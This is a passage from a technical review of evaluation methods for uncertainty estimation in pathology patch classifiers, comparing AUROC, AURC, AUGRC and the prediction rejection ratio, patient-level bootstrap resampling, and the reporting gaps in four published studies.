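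If the single network's label stays fixed, that last problem can be solved by measuring the uncertainty of that label. For a patch that the single network calls tumour, the score would be 1 − *m*, where *m* is the ensemble's average tumour score. When the ensemble confidently predicts healthy tissue, *m* is near 0, so the label "tumour" gets an uncertainty near 1. With this score, the AUROC in the last column returns to 0.875. Entropy cannot solve the problem because it is the same for *m* and 1 − *m*.

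Both tests are relevant in practice. A hospital with a locked commercial product keeps the product's labels and wants to know which to doubt, so it needs the test that holds the set of errors fixed. A laboratory that builds its own classifier would use the ensemble's labels as well, so it needs the result on the ensemble's own errors. Counting the patches misclassified by both, by only the single network and by only the ensemble would show how the two sets of errors overlap.

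Jaeger and colleagues focus on the second situation. They point out that any method that changes the classifier is tested on its own set of correct and incorrect predictions, so it could gain AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, they found that ConfidNet had a higher misprediction AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet is an extra module that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives the true class. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and a measure that combines accuracy with error detection ranked Monte Carlo dropout higher on both collections.

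### Two kinds of risk-coverage curve

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the combined measure. Coverage is the share of patches that the classifier decides itself, and risk is the error rate among those patches. AURC averages this risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It equals 1 minus the area under the accuracy-reject curve if both use plain accuracy.

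Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, argued against this measure in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Their main objection is that it gives too much weight to confident errors. If the classifier keeps only the patch it is most confident about and has misclassified it, the risk is 100%. Among 10,000 patches, one error at the most confident position adds as much to the AURC as about 14 errors in the middle of the ranking.

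A few very confident errors can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, one method had higher accuracy and a higher misprediction AUROC than the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, but a worse AURC because of a handful of its 446 errors. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both methods and found photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Ling and colleagues' corrections to CAMELYON show that tissue collections contain such cases too, so a few bad labels could decide which method appears best.

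Traub and colleagues instead divide the undetected errors by the number of all patches, including rejected ones. In the ten-patch example, one error remains after the classifier rejects three patches. The ordinary risk is 1/7, or 14.3%, and the new risk is 1/10, or 10%. Rejecting a correct answer leaves the new risk unchanged, whereas it raises the ordinary one. The area under the new curve is the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized". With *A* for the misprediction AUROC and *a* for accuracy, it is

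AUGRC = (1 − A) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

This measure is the share of all patches that are undetected errors, averaged over every possible rejection rate. It also equals the chance that, of two randomly chosen patches, the first is an error and has the higher confidence. For the single network in the example, it is 0.125 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²/2 = 0.040. For the two ensembles, it is 0.035 and 0.025, so the correction improves their scores.

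Traub and colleagues ranked 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets, including CAMELYON17. Ranking by AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

Because the formula needs only accuracy and AUROC, it also works on published results. Thagaard and colleagues gave both for each method, measured on its own errors, which leads to these AUGRC values:

| Test slides | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
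|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, familiar hospitals | 1.95% | 1.72% | 1.93% |
| Breast cancer, new hospital | 1.36% | 1.37% | 1.11% |
| Colon cancer, new hospital | 6.07% | 6.33% | 6.06% |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble both beat the single network on all three sets when scored by AUROC. Under AUGRC, Monte Carlo dropout is ahead only at the familiar hospitals and falls behind on colon cancer, where its network was less accurate. The ensemble keeps a clear advantage only at the new hospital. Some of these changes may again be luck, since the accuracies come from separate training runs, but they show how much a comparison of AUROCs can miss when the methods make different errors.

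The AUGRC has two weaknesses. A more accurate classifier can get a better AUGRC even if its uncertainty score is worse, so accuracy and AUROC should be reported alongside it. The AUGRC also averages over rejection rates that no laboratory would use, such as sending 90% of patches to a pathologist. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the useful range. An even simpler measure is the number of undetected errors per 1,000 patches when a pathologist checks the most uncertain 5% or 20%.

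Plain accuracy also gives a missed metastasis and a false alarm equal weight. If a classifier makes 80 false alarms on a slide and misses two tumour patches, the false alarms make up almost all of the errors, although the misses could matter far more. The AUGRC can weight errors differently, but the short formula above then no longer applies.

### The prediction rejection ratio and the moving cut-off

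Oh and colleagues preferred the prediction rejection ratio to AUROC, to avoid a bias from the classifier's accuracy. In the ratio's usual definition, a pathologist corrects each rejected answer, and the curve shows the errors that remain as a share of all patches. This is the same curve that the AUGRC uses. The ratio places a method between random rejection and perfect rejection:

ratio = (area with random order − area with the score's order) / (area with random order − area with perfect order)

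For the ten patches and the single network, the area is 0.10 for random order, 0.04 for ordering by the score and 0.02 for perfect order. The ratio is (0.10 − 0.04)/(0.10 − 0.02) = 0.06/0.08, or 75%.

Inserting the AUGRC formula gives a simple result. Random order has an area of (1 − a)/2, perfect order has an area of (1 − a)²/2, and the accuracy cancels out, leaving

ratio = 2A − 1

An AUROC of 0.875 corresponds to a prediction rejection ratio of 75%, as in the example. When answers are either right or wrong, the ratio is therefore the AUROC on a different scale, so it cannot be less biased than AUROC. It is also the Cliff's delta that Tchokponhoue and colleagues report. The objection from Oh and colleagues does apply to the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals the error rate when the score is useless. They also warn that a very poor classifier can have a high prediction rejection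 ratio, so they report accuracy alongside it.

AUROC does not change if a classifier makes twice as many errors of the same kinds, but it does change with the kinds of error. That is why it rose with the cut-off on the Dutch patches of Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, although the single network and its uncertainty score stayed the same. Here are the other two measures for the same cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Accuracy | AUROC | Prediction rejection ratio | AUGRC |
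|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 0.723 | 45% | 1.89% |
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 0.798 | 60% | 1.96% |
| 0.9 | 87.5% | 0.879 | 76% | 2.10% |

AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio are better at the cut-off of 0.9, which has almost twice as many errors as 0.1. The AUGRC is better at 0.1, but the difference is small because the additional errors at 0.9 are mostly easy to detect. Both rankings are the same on the Swedish patches. A comparison should therefore fix the cut-off using validation patients.

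### What 40,940 patches from 129 slides are worth

Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so a network that gets one of them wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors on a slide are unrelated and 1 if all its patches are right or wrong together. If each slide supplies *m* patches, *n* patches carry as much information about average accuracy as

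n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 40,940 Dutch patches come from 129 slides, or about 317 per slide. If ρ is 0.1, which is an assumption, they are worth 40,940 / 32.6, or about 1,250 independent patches. Taking twice as many patches from the same slides would add fewer than 20 to this number, while taking the same number per slide from twice as many slides would double it.

The tumour patches provide even less independent information. About 20,500 of them come from only 49 slides, so they are equivalent to about 480 independent patches under the same assumption. The 3,480 lobular tumour patches from 14 Swedish slides are equivalent to about 135. Slides with large tumours probably supply more patches than the others, which would lower these numbers further.

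The number of independent patches matters because the differences between the three methods are small. At an accuracy of 91.4% and a misprediction AUROC of 0.80, a standard formula puts the standard error of the AUROC at about 0.005 if all 40,940 patches are independent, but at about 0.026 if there are effectively only 1,250. An ensemble's AUROC gain of 0.03 would look very convincing with the smaller error but doubtful with the larger one.

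Testing the methods on the same patches helps, because a difficult slide lowers the AUROC of all of them. If the AUROCs of two methods have a correlation of 0.9 across possible test sets, the standard error of their difference falls to about 0.012. A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this without assuming a value for either correlation:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
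2. Include every patch from each patient drawn, and include them twice if the patient came up twice.
3. Compute the difference between each method and the baseline on this new set.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the collection does not identify patients, resampling whole slides is the next best choice. Resampling single patches would make the interval for accuracy nearly six times too narrow if ρ is 0.1. The bootstrap also needs enough patients. With two test slides per centre, as at Mehrtens and colleagues' familiar centres, it can produce only three different sets of slides for each centre.

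*Beyond Accuracy*, the retinal benchmark, used 1,000 paired resamples, but some of its collections lacked patient identifiers. It also searched for pairs of nearly identical images across the training and test sets and inspected the most similar pairs by hand. This check is also useful for public pathology slides, since several collections overlap.

Traub and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples from the test images and used them as the data for a significance test. Because the researcher chooses the number of samples, drawing more can make almost any difference significant. The interval for the difference does not have this problem. A study that tests three methods against the baseline should also correct for having three chances of a lucky result. The Holm correction, which Traub and colleagues use, compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest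 with 0.05.

### Training runs and centres

A bootstrap over patients shows how much the result depends on the test set, but it leaves the networks fixed, as *Beyond Accuracy* acknowledges. Repeating the training from new random starts shows how much the result varies between training runs. Five runs per method seem a reasonable minimum, given how volatile Jaeger and colleagues found their CAMELYON results. The variation between runs is also useful for judging a method, because a laboratory that trains only one network could get an unlucky one, while averaging makes an ensemble less dependent on any one start.

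Cross-validation, which trains on different parts of the data in turn, is only a partial substitute. Tchokponhoue and colleagues trained on five folds and used t-tests across the folds to compare methods. Any two of the training sets share three-quarters of their slides, and all five models were tested on the same slides. The five results are therefore not independent, and the t-tests may make differences look more certain than they are.

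Results from different hospitals should stay separate, because pooling them can make a useless score look good. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of patches wrong at one hospital and 30% wrong at another, with equally many patches from each. An uncertainty score that gives every patch at the first hospital the same low value and every patch at the second the same high value has an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors within each hospital, no better than guessing. On the pooled patches its AUROC is 0.72, because most of the errors come from the second hospital.

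Slides within a centre also differ. Mehrtens and colleagues reported median accuracy and calibration over slides, but the median does not show how poor the results are on the worst slides. A laboratory most needs to know about those, so the full range for each centre would be a better summary.

### Four pathology studies checked against these steps

The table applies the protocol to the three main patch studies and to the slide-level study of foundation models. "Apparently" marks an inference from the paper's description. For instance, Pocevičiūtė and colleagues report the same accuracy for all methods at each cut-off, which suggests that they tested every method on the single network's errors. All five of their networks had a dropout layer, so the baseline and Monte Carlo dropout probably shared weights.

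None of the four studies reports a confidence interval from resampling patients or slides, and none compares the methods at equal total compute. These gaps would be the easiest to close, because researchers who have kept their predictions and computing times could do so without training more models.

| Step | Thagaard and colleagues | Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | Mehrtens and colleagues | Tchokponhoue and colleagues |
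|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods tested | No test-time augmentation | All three | All three on patches | No test-time augmentation |
| Same weights for baseline and Monte Carlo dropout | No | Apparently | Apparently not | Not reported |
| Network trained without dropout | Yes | No | Apparently | Not reported |
| Equal tuning | Not reported | No, dropout rate copied | No, augmentation not tuned | Partly, dropout rate fixed |
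| Validation data split by | Not reported | Not reported | Patch | Patient on CAMELYON17 |
| Predictions per image | Dropout 50, ensemble 5 | Dropout 50, ensemble 5, augmentation 50 | Dropout 10, ensemble 5, augmentation 10 | Dropout 15, ensemble 5 |
| Results at equal passes | Not reported | Dropout and augmentation only | Dropout and augmentation only | Not reported |
| Results at equal total cost | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
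| Combinations of the three methods | No | No | Yes | No |
| Errors to find | Each method's own | Apparently the single network's | Each method's own | Each method's own |
| Measure of error detection | AUROC and precision-recall area | AUROC | Area under accuracy-reject curve | Cliff's delta and errors among kept slides |
| Interval from resampling patients or slides | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
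| Repeated training | Not reported | Not reported | Five runs | Five folds |
| Each centre separate | New hospitals only | New hospital only | Unseen centres only | Not reported |
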